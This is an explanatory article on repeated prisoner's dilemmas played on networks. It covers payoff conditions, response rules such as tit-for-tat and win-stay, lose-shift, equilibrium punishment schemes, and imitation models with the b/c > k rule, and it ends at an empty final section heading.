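# Repeated prisoner's dilemmas on networks: how agents respond to their neighbours and when cooperation lasts

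## The game, the network and the ways an agent can respond

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, yet both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the repeated version, the same players meet round after round, so each can respond to what the other did earlier. In the networked version, each player has a limited set of neighbours and plays the game with all of them. Together, the two versions model a common situation in which people, animals or programs deal repeatedly with the same few partners, gain in the short run by withholding help, and have no authority over them that could compel them to help.

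Researchers were already studying the repeated game by the 1960s, and the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980 drew much wider attention to it. Programs played the game against one another, and a very simple rule called tit-for-tat won. Interest in the network dates mostly from 1992, when Martin Nowak and Robert May placed agents with no memory of past partners on a grid and found that cooperators could survive in clusters. Repetition and network structure explain cooperation differently, and much of the later literature tries to work out which of them, if either, is operating in a given case.

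### The payoffs

Four payoffs define the general game. A player who defects against a cooperator earns T, the temptation. Two cooperators earn R each, the reward, and two defectors earn P each, the punishment. A player who cooperates with a defector earns S, the sucker's payoff. *Prisoner's Dilemma* (Pereira and Martinez, 2009) gives the usual conditions as T > R > P > S and R > (S + T)/2. Under the first condition, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. The second matters only when the game is repeated. It ensures that two players can't earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

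Much of the theory uses a special case called the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c, and a defector does neither. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. With b = 3 and c = 1, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

Experimenters often avoid negative payoffs, which can make the same game look different. *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation* used T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0, which are the payoffs of the b = 3, c = 1 game doubled and then raised by 2. Donation games are the prisoner's dilemmas in which defecting gains the same amount against a cooperator as against a defector (T − R = P − S). Many prisoner's dilemmas lack this property, and a threshold derived for donation games need not hold for them.

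If the players meet only once, self-interest leads both to defect, but repetition can change this. Let δ be the continuation probability, the chance that another round follows the current one. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9. Economists often treat δ as patience instead. In *Collaboration in Social Networks*, Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin (2011) let the game run forever and multiply the payoff from t rounds ahead by δ^t. Both approaches give the same expected total payoff, because a game that may stop after any round has probability δ^t of lasting another t rounds.

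Suppose one player cooperates until the partner defects, and defects in every round after that. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) calculate the partner's earnings in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*. A partner who always cooperates earns b − c per round for an expected 1/(1 − δ) rounds, while one who always defects earns b once and then nothing. Cooperating therefore earns more if (b − c)/(1 − δ) > b, which simplifies to δ > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another round has to exceed one third.

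### Adding the network

On a network each agent is a node, and a link joins two agents who play each other. An agent's degree, k, is the number of its neighbours. In each round the agent plays one game per link and, in most set-ups, adds up its payoffs.

With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, receives 3 × 3 = 9 whatever it does. Its payoff is 5 if it cooperates with all four neighbours and 9 if it defects. The difference is kc = 4, however many neighbours cooperate. Yet on a network where every agent has four neighbours, each gets 8 per round if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. Because an agent's choice doesn't affect what it receives in the same round, it can gain from cooperating only through its neighbours' later choices.

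### One action or several, and what agents see

The example assumed that the agent treats all four neighbours alike. Under single-action play it must, because it makes one choice per round and that choice applies to every neighbour. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, note that the vast majority of spatial models work this way, as did the experiment they analysed. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) calls single-action play the "Broadcast model". Under link-by-link play the agent may cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. Su et al. (2016), in *Interactive diversity promotes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, call this interactive diversity.

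Whether an agent chooses a separate action for each link or a single action for all of them matters when it responds to the one defector among its four neighbours. With separate actions, it can stop helping only the defector. This saves it 1, so it earns 6 if nobody else changes, and the three cooperators lose nothing. With a single action, it must either keep cooperating with all four neighbours or defect against all four. Defecting takes 3 from each neighbour, including the three cooperators, who may then defect in response.

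In some models, agents choose their actions link by link but apply one decision rule to all their neighbours. In *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025), for example, a separate repeated game runs along each link, so an agent that plays tit-for-tat with every neighbour can cooperate on some links and defect on others.

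The other design choice is whether agents can observe their neighbours' actions, their neighbours' payoffs, or both. The players in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) observe only their neighbours' actions, though they can also send those neighbours costless messages. The participants studied by Grujić and colleagues saw both actions and payoffs after every round.

Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, varied whether participants could see their neighbours' earnings. Participants played 50 rounds of single-action play on a four-by-four grid whose edges wrapped around, so that everyone had four neighbours. Eighty participants saw what their neighbours did and how much they earned, while another 64 saw only what they did. Only the first group therefore had the information needed to copy whoever was earning more. The payoffs were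 T = 6, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, which is a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 and 1 added to every payoff.

### The response rules

The table defines the rules that recur most often. Where a rule mentions a partner, theorists designed it for two players.

| Rule | What the agent does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defects in every round | Nothing |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then repeats the partner's last action | The partner's last action |
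| Generous tit-for-tat | Plays tit-for-tat, but sometimes cooperates after a defection, with a fixed probability | The partner's last action |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeats its last action after earning T or R, switches after earning P or S | Its own last action and payoff |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for good | Whether the partner has ever defected |
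| Conditional cooperation | Cooperates more often when more of its neighbours cooperated in the last round | The neighbours' last actions |
| Payoff-based imitation | Copies the action or strategy of a neighbour who earned more | The neighbours' actions or strategies, and their payoffs |
| Learning from one's own reward | Repeats what has paid well for it and drops what has not | Its own actions and payoffs |

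Tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift prescribe different actions only after the agent's own defection. This difference matters when agents make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident. In the next round the victim retaliates while the culprit, copying the victim's earlier cooperation, cooperates again. They then swap roles every round until another mistake breaks the pattern. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover quickly from the same accident. The culprit earns T and defects again, while the victim earns S and switches to defection. Both then earn P and switch back to cooperation.

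Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, calculated how often each such rule cooperates with a copy of itself over an infinitely long game, as mistakes become very rare. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates essentially all the time and tit-for-tat half the time. Their version of grim trigger, which depends only on the previous round, almost never cooperates. Rules can also depend on more than one previous round. Sun and colleagues distinguish reactive-n strategies, which use the partner's last n actions, from memory-n strategies, which use the last n actions of both players.

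Two-player rules carry over directly to link-by-link play, since an agent can run a separate copy on each link. When an agent must choose a single action for all its neighbours, tit-for-tat is undefined if they acted differently, for example if three cooperated and one did not. To handle such cases, Dall'Asta and colleagues let each agent pick a subset of its neighbours and cooperate for as long as everyone in that subset does. Conditional cooperation instead depends on how many neighbours cooperated. People in experiments often follow a variant called moody conditional cooperation, in which cooperation by neighbours encourages a player to cooperate mainly if the player also cooperated in the previous round.

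Payoff-based imitation also covers a family of rules. In the rule that *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls "Imitate if Better", an agent picks a neighbour at random and copies that neighbour's strategy if the neighbour has earned more. Under unconditional imitation, the agent copies the best earner in the whole neighbourhood. Under the Fermi rule, a smoother version, the agent copies a neighbour with probability 1/(1 + exp[−σ(π′ − π)]), where π is the agent's own payoff, π′ is the neighbour's, and σ sets how strongly the difference counts. If the cooperator in the example, earning 5, compares itself with a neighbour earning 9, it copies that neighbour with probability 0.98 when σ = 1 and 0.60 when σ = 0.1. When σ is low, agents quite often copy a neighbour who has earned less.

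Imitation rules also differ in whether the agent considers its own payoff. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (2023) contrasts pairwise comparison with death-birth updating. Under pairwise comparison, the agent gives equal weight to its own payoff and the neighbour's. Under death-birth updating, it ignores its own payoff and chooses among its neighbours' strategies, favouring those that earned more.

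Learning from one's own reward needs less information than any of these. In its simplest form, the agent has an aspiration level, a payoff it regards as good enough, and tends to switch strategies when it earns less. Win-stay, lose-shift amounts to an aspiration level between P and R. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) treats self-learning and the imitation of others as the two basic ways to update a strategy. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations* (2018) points out that a self-evaluating agent, unlike a pure imitator, can return to a strategy that none of its neighbours is using.

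### Changing an action and changing a strategy

When a tit-for-tat player defects because its partner defected, it changes its action but not its strategy. Evolutionary models usually add a slower process in which agents also change their strategies. In the model of Sun and colleagues, agents play long enough for the frequency of each outcome on each link to settle. One randomly chosen agent then revises its strategy. It occasionally tries a random strategy, but otherwise it copies a neighbour and is more likely to copy one that earns more. Murase and colleagues separate the two processes in the same way.

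The lattice experiments have no such second process. Grujić and colleagues test for imitation by checking whether a player's next action matches the last action of the best-earning neighbour. But "imitation" can also mean copying a neighbour's strategy, which can have the opposite effect. If the best-earning neighbour is a tit-for-tat player who is retaliating, an agent who copies the action defects against everyone, while an agent who copies the strategy will cooperate with anyone who cooperates. The two kinds of imitation are the same only in models where agents have no memory and each either always cooperates or always defects.

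### Links, responses or both

Direct reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because partners respond to each other's past actions. It requires memory and a high enough chance of meeting again, but it doesn't require a network, since the condition δ > c/b was derived for a single pair. Network reciprocity is cooperation that lasts because fixed links let cooperators cluster, even if their strategies have no memory.

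Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019), in *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, illustrate network reciprocity with four unconditional cooperators in a square block on a grid, surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and pays for four, so it earns 2b − 4c. A defector at the edge of the block touches one cooperator and earns b. With b = 3 and c = 1 the defector is ahead, 3 to 2. With b = 5 the cooperators are ahead, 6 to 5, and a defector who copies its better-earning neighbour will join them. (For one common imitation rule, when payoffs have only a slight influence on who copies whom, the general condition is b/c > k.)

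Even with b = 5, though, a cooperator in that block would earn 10 in the next round by defecting. The cluster survives because agents copy successful neighbours rather than working out their own best reply. Dercole and colleagues doubt that copying makes sense here, since a successful neighbour may owe its earnings to a quite different neighbourhood. They also observe that network reciprocity vanishes once memoryless agents choose the move with the highest payoff in the next round. Cimini and Sánchez (2014) analysed many update rules in *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* and found no network reciprocity under any of them that ignores neighbours' payoffs.

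When cooperation lasts on a network, the links, the agents' responses, or both may be sustaining it. Ohtsuki and Nowak's model includes both mechanisms, and the balance between them depends on δ, the probability of another round. Only network reciprocity can support cooperation when another round is unlikely, but the network adds little when another round is almost certain.

The mechanism is harder to identify in experiments. Experimenters mainly use a shuffled control, in which neighbours change every round. Grujić and colleagues had data from 15 groups with fixed neighbours and 10 with shuffled ones, each of 16 players over 25 rounds. Shuffling breaks up both clusters and relationships, so a difference between the two conditions would show that lasting links matter, but not which mechanism is responsible. To separate the mechanisms, experimenters need a second change, such as hiding payoffs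 so that nobody can copy the top earner, or letting players respond to each neighbour separately.

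## Equilibrium theory: when far-sighted agents punish defection

Game theorists usually assume that agents plan ahead and care about their total payoff over the whole game. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In a repeated game, a Nash equilibrium can rely on threats that deter defection even though the agents making them would never want to carry them out. Theorists therefore often look for a sequential equilibrium, which also requires each agent's prescribed action to be its best choice after any history, including one with a defection the strategies don't prescribe, given consistent beliefs about whatever it hasn't seen. On networks, most of the difficulty is in designing punishments that meet this stricter requirement.

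### Separate actions for separate neighbours

Under link-by-link play, if two neighbours both use grim trigger on the link between them, the earlier calculation for a single pair applies, and cooperating is a best reply when δ ≥ c/b. The threat is also credible, because once each expects the other to defect forever, a player who helps loses c and gets nothing in return.

This condition doesn't depend on the agent's degree. An agent who defects on all k links at once gains kc and then loses k(b − c) in every later round, so k cancels. The shape of the network doesn't matter either, which is why Nava's survey *Repeated Games and Networks* (2015) treats this case as trivial.

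Cooperation on one link can help sustain cooperation on another only if the links differ and agents can learn of defection on links other than their own. A pair who meet rarely may cooperate because each would also lose more frequent partners by cheating, provided those partners find out. *Cooperative networks with robust private monitoring* distinguishes networks in which an agent's other neighbours see its deviation and punish it at once from networks in which they don't see it. In the second kind, they learn of the deviation only through changes in behaviour that spread from link to link, which takes time.

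### One action for everyone

Under single-action play, an agent who punishes a defector also hurts innocent neighbours, who may not know why. If they follow the same rule, they defect in turn, and so do their neighbours. Theorists call this rule a contagion strategy, in which an agent cooperates until it sees a defection and then defects forever.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied contagion among players with no lasting neighbours. Pei (2023) explains the reasoning in *Lecture 16*. Players are paired at random each round and can't recognise one another. A defector gains once, but its victim defects on the next partner, who defects on another, and eventually the defection spreads back to the player who started it. Sufficiently patient players therefore have no reason to defect first. The threat can fail, however, because the first victim may prefer to keep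 cooperating. It believes that almost everyone else is still cooperating, and defecting would hasten the collapse of cooperation.

On a fixed network we can calculate exactly when this happens. Suppose the network is a tree, meaning that it has no cycles and only one path joins any two agents. An agent has k neighbours, one of whom has just defected and will keep defecting. The other k − 1 are still cooperating and can learn of the defection only through this agent.

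- If the agent defects, it receives (k − 1)b in this round and nothing afterwards, because all its neighbours then defect too.
- If it tolerates the defector and goes on cooperating, it receives (k − 1)b and pays kc in every round, for a total of [(k − 1)b − kc]/(1 − δ).

Tolerance pays more when [(k − 1)b − kc]/(1 − δ) > (k − 1)b, which simplifies to

δ > kc/((k − 1)b).

Delaying punishment by one round gives the same threshold. The agent loses kc now and gains (k − 1)b in the next round, so the delay is worthwhile when δ(k − 1)b > kc.

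With b = 3, c = 1 and k = 4, the threshold is 4/9. Deterring the first defection still requires δ ≥ 1/3, because k cancels as before. Simple contagion therefore works only for δ between 1/3 and 4/9, or an expected game length of 1.5 to 1.8 rounds. At δ = 0.4, the victim earns 9 by punishing and about 8.3 by tolerating, so it punishes. At δ = 0.5, it earns 9 by punishing and 10 by tolerating, so it values future rounds too much to punish. Cooperation then fails because its neighbour can defect without being punished, earning 12 per round instead of 8 if all four of its own neighbours are equally tolerant.

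Nava and Piccione (2013) derive a general version of these limits in *Efficiency in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*. For the donation game, it implies that an agent with m defecting neighbours punishes as long as δ < kc/((k − m)b). For an agent with four neighbours, the limit rises from 4/9 when one has defected to 2/3 when two have, and when three have, the agent punishes at any δ. Agents become more willing to punish as defection spreads because they have fewer cooperating neighbours to lose.

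A higher degree has the opposite effect. With one defecting neighbour, the limit is 2/3 for an agent with two neighbours and 0.37 for an agent with ten. The best-connected agent therefore determines whether the threat is credible throughout the network, and Nava illustrates the problem with an agent at the centre of a star. The threat is hardest to make credible in trees. In networks with cycles, an agent's other neighbours may be about to defect anyway because news of the defection reaches them by another route, so tolerating it does less to protect cooperation with them.

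Kandori's own solution was to consider games in which a player loses so much by cooperating with a defector that a victim has reason to stop cooperating. Donation games rule this out, because the loss from cooperating with a defector and the gain from defecting on a cooperator are both c. Pei adds that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

### Remedies for too much patience

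Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, kept contagious punishment but made it milder. In one version, all players see the same random draw after every round. Punishment continues with probability q, and otherwise the draw returns everyone to cooperation. A player deciding whether to punish then weights the next round of punishment by δq instead of δ.

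The same device works on the tree, where δq must lie between 1/3 and 4/9. If δ = 0.9, agents can choose q = 0.44, which gives δq of about 0.4. They then forgive everything with probability 0.56 after each round. *Public randomization in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction* (Cho, 2011) uses a public draw on networks where agents see only their neighbours' actions, and constructs an equilibrium in which cooperation eventually resumes after any history.

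Ellison also removed the need for the public draw by having the players split the rounds into N separate games, played in turn. With N = 9, rounds 1, 10, 19, … form one game and rounds 2, 11, 20, … form another, so a defection in round 1 has no consequences until round 10. At δ = 0.9, the weight on the next round of the same game is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, which is inside the window. A suitable N always exists if δ is above the ratio of the window's two limits, (k − 1)/k, or 3/4 when k = 4. Below that ratio, there may be no suitable N. At δ = 0.5, for example, N = 1 gives a weight of 0.5, which is too high, and N = 2 gives 0.25, which is too low.

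The two methods differ in how well they tolerate mistakes. According to Pei, cooperation under the amnesty survives small, independent errors. Without the public draw, cooperation eventually breaks down, although very patient players who rarely err still earn nearly the full cooperative payoff. Both methods have more trouble with players who always defect. After an amnesty, a player who suspects that many others always defect may have no reason to start cooperating again.

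Nava and Piccione (2014), in *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring*, raise two further objections to splitting the game on a fixed network. First, an agent who defects in one of the N games never cooperates again in that game, and defection eventually spreads through the agent's whole connected part of the network. Second, all agents must split the rounds in the same way, which may be impossible if some are more patient than others.

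### What agents have to know about the network

When agents are patient enough and can share information, the shape of the network matters little. Nava's survey describes a 1996 model by Ben-Porath and Kahneman in which agents publicly announce what they have seen. At least two observers for each agent are enough, because the community can then act on conflicting reports. Most results of this type assume that everyone knows the entire network.

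Cooperation is harder to restore after a mistake without public announcements or random draws. If agents punish for a fixed number of rounds and then stop, two neighbours of the same agent may have seen different things and so expect it to stop punishing at different times. The agent must take the same action towards both, so it can't meet both expectations, and each apparent breach can set off a new punishment.

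Theorists have avoided this clash by restricting the network or by letting agents communicate. Xue's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Local Interaction* constructs an equilibrium for patient players, which Nava's survey describes as limited to line-shaped networks. On a line, punishments spread outwards and stop at the ends. *Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction* lets agents communicate with their neighbours, as does the 2025 folk theorem mentioned earlier.

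Nava and Piccione's 2014 model allows no communication and requires agents to know much less. Each agent knows only who its neighbours are, sees only their actions, and chooses one action for all of them. For agents who care only about their long-run average payoff, the solution is balanced retaliation. Each pair of neighbours keeps count of the defections that each still owes the other, and an agent cooperates once it owes none.

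Suppose one agent on a ring of six defects by mistake in round 1. Its two neighbours defect in round 2, their other neighbours in round 3, and the agent on the far side in round 4. That last agent's single defection matches the one it received from each neighbour. All six have then defected exactly once, and cooperation resumes everywhere.

Agents who discount the future can't follow this rule after every history, because the debts may become too large to be worth settling. Nava and Piccione therefore limit the punishment for a defection to two rounds, during which the culprit goes on cooperating. In the donation game, the culprit gains c on each link by defecting and then loses b in each of the next two rounds, so the punishment deters defection if δ + δ² > c/b. With b/c = 3, δ only has to exceed about 0.26, though the rest of the proof requires δ close to 1.

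The victim now has a reason to punish. If it spares the culprit, the two defect on each other for two rounds, and the victim still has to carry out the punishment afterwards. Sparing the culprit only postpones the victim's losses with its other neighbours, which is worth little to a patient agent. Patience therefore makes the victim willing to punish when punishments are short, whereas under permanent contagion it made the victim tolerate defection.

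On a tree with n agents, cooperation returns everywhere within 3n rounds. On networks with cycles, the proof depends on a peculiar belief. An agent who sees a neighbour defect concludes that this neighbour has no other neighbours, and so never expects the defection to come back by another route. This belief is consistent with what the agent has seen, but it is false on a ring. Nava and Piccione accept that agents may always expect cooperation to return within two rounds while defections keep circulating. For such networks, they have shown that the strategy is rational given those beliefs, but not that cooperation returns.

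### Which networks support the most cooperation

The problem with contagion arises partly because cooperation in these models is all or nothing. Whenever δ exceeds c/b, agents strictly prefer to cooperate, and they still prefer to, though less strongly, after the first defection. *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2013) lets agents choose how much to cooperate. At the highest level they can sustain, they are exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so a single defection by a neighbour makes them punish. Grim trigger then supports the most cooperation possible. This result holds when agents know who has observed whom, as they do if the network is fixed and known to all. Nava reports that additional links then increase the cooperation every agent can sustain.

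The proof assumes that an agent's benefit from another's effort is either zero or grows more slowly as the effort increases. A donation game in which agents choose only whether to give doesn't satisfy this assumption. Wolitzky's 2014 corrigendum fixes an error in the proof and adds an assumption about agents on the shortest path between two others.

Ali and Miller, whose 2013 model Nava also describes, reach a more specific conclusion for link-by-link play. Each agent knows the network but sees only its own interactions. Linked partners meet at random times and agree on the stakes before choosing whether to cooperate. If no agent may have more than d links, agents do best in separate groups of d + 1 in which everyone is linked to everyone else. News of a defection spreads fastest in such a group, so its members can trust one another with higher stakes. Balmaceda and Escobar (2013), in *Trust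 in Cohesive Communities*, find that the same design is best in a trust game. In their account, close-knit groups do well because members share some common knowledge of past play and can coordinate their punishments.

These conclusions depend on agents being equally patient. Haag and Lagunoff, in a 2006 model that Nava summarises, let patience vary and ask how a planner should link agents who must each take the same action towards all their neighbours. If the planner knows how patient each agent is, the best network has a core of patient cooperators and a fringe of impatient defectors. The patient agents tolerate neighbouring free riders and base their cooperation on their other neighbours' behaviour, although such tolerance destroys simple contagion.

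### Looking a few rounds ahead

The agents in these proofs calculate over an unlimited future. Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2018), in *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties*, ask how much foresight cooperation needs. Each of their agents is at any time either an unconditional defector or a conditional cooperator. When a neighbour exploits a conditional cooperator, the cooperator stops playing with that neighbour, but not with its others, for a random number of rounds and then tries again. Neither agent earns anything from their link during the pause.

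In each round, every agent reconsiders its strategy with a small probability u. An agent that reconsiders predicts its total payoff over the next h rounds as a cooperator and as a defector, assuming that its neighbours won't change, and picks the strategy with the higher total. It doesn't need to see anyone else's payoff.

If h = 1, defecting always wins. With an unlimited horizon, the condition for cooperating follows from a comparison of payoffs per round. Let k_C be the number of cooperating neighbours, and P the long-run chance that a cooperator is willing to play with a given defector in a given round. A cooperator earns k_C(b − c) from the cooperators and loses (k − k_C)Pc to the defectors. As a defector it would receive k_C·P·b, because its cooperating neighbours would mostly refuse to play. Cooperation pays more when

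b/c > 1 + (k/k_C) × P/(1 − P).

At u = 0.05, the value used in the main simulations, P is about 0.2. An agent with one cooperating neighbour then needs b/c above 2.03 if it has four neighbours in total, and above 3.06 if it has eight. When all its neighbours cooperate, it needs b/c above 1.26 at any degree. Degree otherwise matters because a cooperator occasionally has to test each defecting neighbour, and a well-connected agent has more of them.

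Dercole and colleagues then simulated networks of 1,000 agents, 1% of them cooperators at the start, with horizons of two to five rounds. Cooperation took over on every type of network once b/c was high enough. The required ratio fell with longer horizons and rose with average degree. When agents instead copied better-earning neighbours, with payoffs strongly influencing the choice, cooperation disappeared even at b/c = 5,000, except on networks with a few very well-connected agents who all started as cooperators.

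From this they argue that reciprocity on each tie explains what other researchers credit to clustering. Sparse, lasting networks help because agents meet the same few partners again and can remember what those partners did. The model accounts for two experimental findings. Cooperation is more common when b/c is high relative to degree, which resembles the b/c > k condition from imitation models, yet participants in several experiments responded to their neighbours' actions and not to their earnings.

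The model doesn't establish that people reason this way. Its agents can refuse to play with individual neighbours, whereas the large experiments that prompted it made participants choose one action for all their neighbours. Dercole and colleagues acknowledge this difference and propose experiments in which participants can decide separately for each neighbour and can abstain. They tested reciprocity mainly against unconditional defection, so a subtler exploitative strategy might do better.

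### Too many equilibria

An equilibrium proof shows that agents have no reason to leave a pattern of behaviour once they all expect it, but not how they come to expect it. Permanent defection by everyone is also an equilibrium, on every network and at every δ. Under link-by-link play with δ ≥ c/b, the two agents on each link can play either grim trigger or permanent defection, regardless of what happens on other links. A four-by-four grid whose edges wrap around has 32 links, and therefore more than four billion equilibria of this kind alone.

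Agents may also agree on the goal but fail to coordinate on the means. In the tree example with δ = 0.9, splitting the rounds into eight, nine or ten games would deter defection equally well, but only if everyone picks the same number.

Some theorists try to choose among equilibria by asking which are safer to play when an agent is unsure of its partner's strategy. Suppose an agent thinks its partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Grim trigger then earns more on average than always defecting if (b − c)/(1 − δ) − c > b, or δ > 2c/(b + c). With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must exceed 1/2. Cooperation is still an equilibrium when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, but an agent this unsure of its partner would earn more on average by always defecting. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) proposes a different critical value for players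 who can talk before they choose their strategies, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in laboratory experiments.

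## Imitating neighbours who earn more

In equilibrium theory, agents cooperate because they foresee punishment. Network reciprocity does not require agents to have foresight or remember their partners. In the simplest models, an agent's strategy is either to always cooperate or to always defect, and it changes strategy only by copying a neighbour, so nobody retaliates against a defector.

### A lone defector on a grid

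Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, studies a close variant of Nowak and May's 1992 model. Agents fill a square grid, and each has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. After each round, all agents update at once by unconditional imitation, in which each copies its highest-earning neighbour unless it earned more itself. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is zero or nearly zero. A cooperator therefore loses almost nothing when it meets a defector, which makes this dilemma milder than a donation game.

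Suppose one agent defects and all the others cooperate.

1. The defector earns 8T. Its neighbours each have seven cooperating neighbours and earn 7, while cooperators further away earn 8. Since T is above 1, all eight neighbours copy the defector.
2. The result is a three-by-three block of defectors, who now mostly meet each other. The one in the centre earns about 0, those in the middle of each side earn 3T, and those at the corners earn 5T. Cooperators touching the block earn 5, 6 or 7, and those one step further out earn 8.
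3. If T is below 6/5, everyone except the central defector switches back, and the cycle starts again. Between 6/5 and 7/5, only the corners switch back at first, leaving a cross that then shrinks to a single defector. Between 7/5 and 8/5, the block stays as it is. Above 8/5, the corners earn more than 8, the most a cooperator can earn, and the block keeps growing.

A lone defector always does well at first, but the neighbours who imitate it reduce one another's earnings. Defection can spread further only if T exceeds 8/5.

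A lone cooperator, by contrast, earns nothing and disappears in one step. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator earns 3 and the defectors alongside earn at most 2T, so the block grows if T is below 3/2. In a three-by-three block, the cooperator in the middle of a side earns 5 and the defector facing it earns 3T, so the block can grow outwards along its sides until T reaches 5/3. Above 5/3 it stops growing, but it survives until T reaches 8/3 because its central member earns 8 and the others copy that member.

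When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, clusters of cooperators and clusters of defectors can both grow. Defectors advance at corners because 5T is more than 8, and cooperators advance along straight edges because 5 is more than 3T. Clusters keep forming, colliding and breaking up, but the share of cooperators settles near 30% from most starting points. Cooperators dominate the grid when T is lower, and defectors dominate when it is higher, with any remaining cooperators in small, mostly static clusters.

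The exact range depends on details such as whether each agent also plays against itself. In the 1992 model it does, according to the simulation notes by Giakoumoglou, Demetriou and Manouselis (2020). This adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff and almost nothing to a defector's. The two comparisons become 5T against 9 and 3T against 6, so the range becomes 9/5 to 2.

A donation game is harder on cooperators, who lose c for each of their eight neighbours. Along a straight front, a cooperator earns 5b − 8c and the defector facing it earns 3b, so cooperators advance only if b/c is above 4. If b/c is between 1.6 and 4, as when b = 3 and c = 1, the front doesn't move. Cooperators at the front keep cooperating because the cooperators behind them earn 8b − 8c, which is more than the defectors' 3b.

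Huberman and Glance objected in 1993 that the patterns depended on everyone updating at the same moment. Nowak and his co-workers replied that the essential results also hold in continuous time, on randomly placed sites, and when the top earner is likely but not certain to be copied. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, compared grids with populations in which anyone can meet anyone, and found that in the prisoner's dilemma a grid helps cooperators only within a small range of payoffs.

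### The rule b/c > k

We can follow each cluster cell by cell on a grid with deterministic copying, but this is impractical on most networks because clusters quickly break into irregular pieces. *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) makes the problem manageable by assuming weak selection, which means that payoffs only slightly influence who copies whom.

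In their main model, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its strategy by death-birth updating. The name comes from biology, where neighbours compete to fill the place of an agent that has died. The population starts with one cooperator in a random position among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no influence, cooperation would take over the population with probability 1/N. Selection "favours" cooperation if the actual probability is higher than 1/N.

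The first of the derivation's two steps is to calculate how strongly cooperators cluster. Let q(C|C) be the share of cooperators among cooperators' neighbours, and q(C|D) the share among defectors' neighbours. The assortment is q(C|C) − q(C|D).

When a defector becomes a cooperator, it has copied one cooperating neighbour, and each of its other k − 1 neighbours is a cooperator with probability q(C|D). The switch therefore creates 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) links between cooperators, on average. When a cooperator becomes a defector, it has copied a defector, so it breaks (k − 1)q(C|C) such links. Under weak selection the two kinds of switch are about equally common, and clustering settles where gains match losses:

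(k − 1)[q(C|C) − q(C|D)] = 1.

Among its k − 1 other neighbours, then, a cooperator has on average one more cooperator than a defector has.

The second step compares payoffs. Suppose a cooperator and a defector are competing to be copied by an agent that lies between them. That agent gives the same benefit, if any, to both, so it drops out of the comparison. The cooperator earns b(k − 1)q(C|C) − kc from its links, and the defector earns b(k − 1)q(C|D). By the equation above, the cooperator's lead is b − kc, which is positive only if

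b/c > k.

With four neighbours and c = 1, the cooperator is behind by 1 when b = 3 and ahead by 1 when b = 5. Ohtsuki and colleagues point out the resemblance to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which animals evolve to help relatives if b/c > 1/r, where r measures how closely related they are. Here 1/k takes the place of r.

The derivation treats the network as a very large tree in which everyone has k neighbours. To test it on other networks, Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated rings, grids, random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links. They used populations of 100 and 500 and ran a million simulations for each probability they estimated. A ratio above k was necessary but not quite sufficient. The fit was worst in small populations and on irregular networks with many links.

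### Why the update rule matters

Ohtsuki and colleagues then changed only how agents revise their strategies. Under the new rule, which they call imitation updating, an agent may also keep its own strategy, with a probability that depends on its own payoff. The condition becomes b/c > k + 2, because defectors at the edge of a cluster earn more than the cooperators they exploit and so are less likely to switch. On a ring, where k = 2, the required ratio rises from 2 to 4.

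Birth-death updating reverses the order. The model first picks an agent from the whole population, favouring high earners, and that agent's strategy then replaces a random neighbour's. Selection never favours cooperation under this rule, however large b/c is. The decisive competition is between a cooperator and a defector who are direct neighbours. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator as a neighbour, so the two receive equal benefits and only the cooperator loses kc.

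The same reasoning applies to the Fermi rule under weak selection, because an agent using it also compares itself with a direct neighbour. Death-birth updating is better for cooperators because competitors are two steps apart, so a cooperator doesn't directly help its competitor. But it also assumes that agents ignore how well their own strategy has been doing, which is strange for a person or a program that can see its own payoffs.

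### A coefficient for any network

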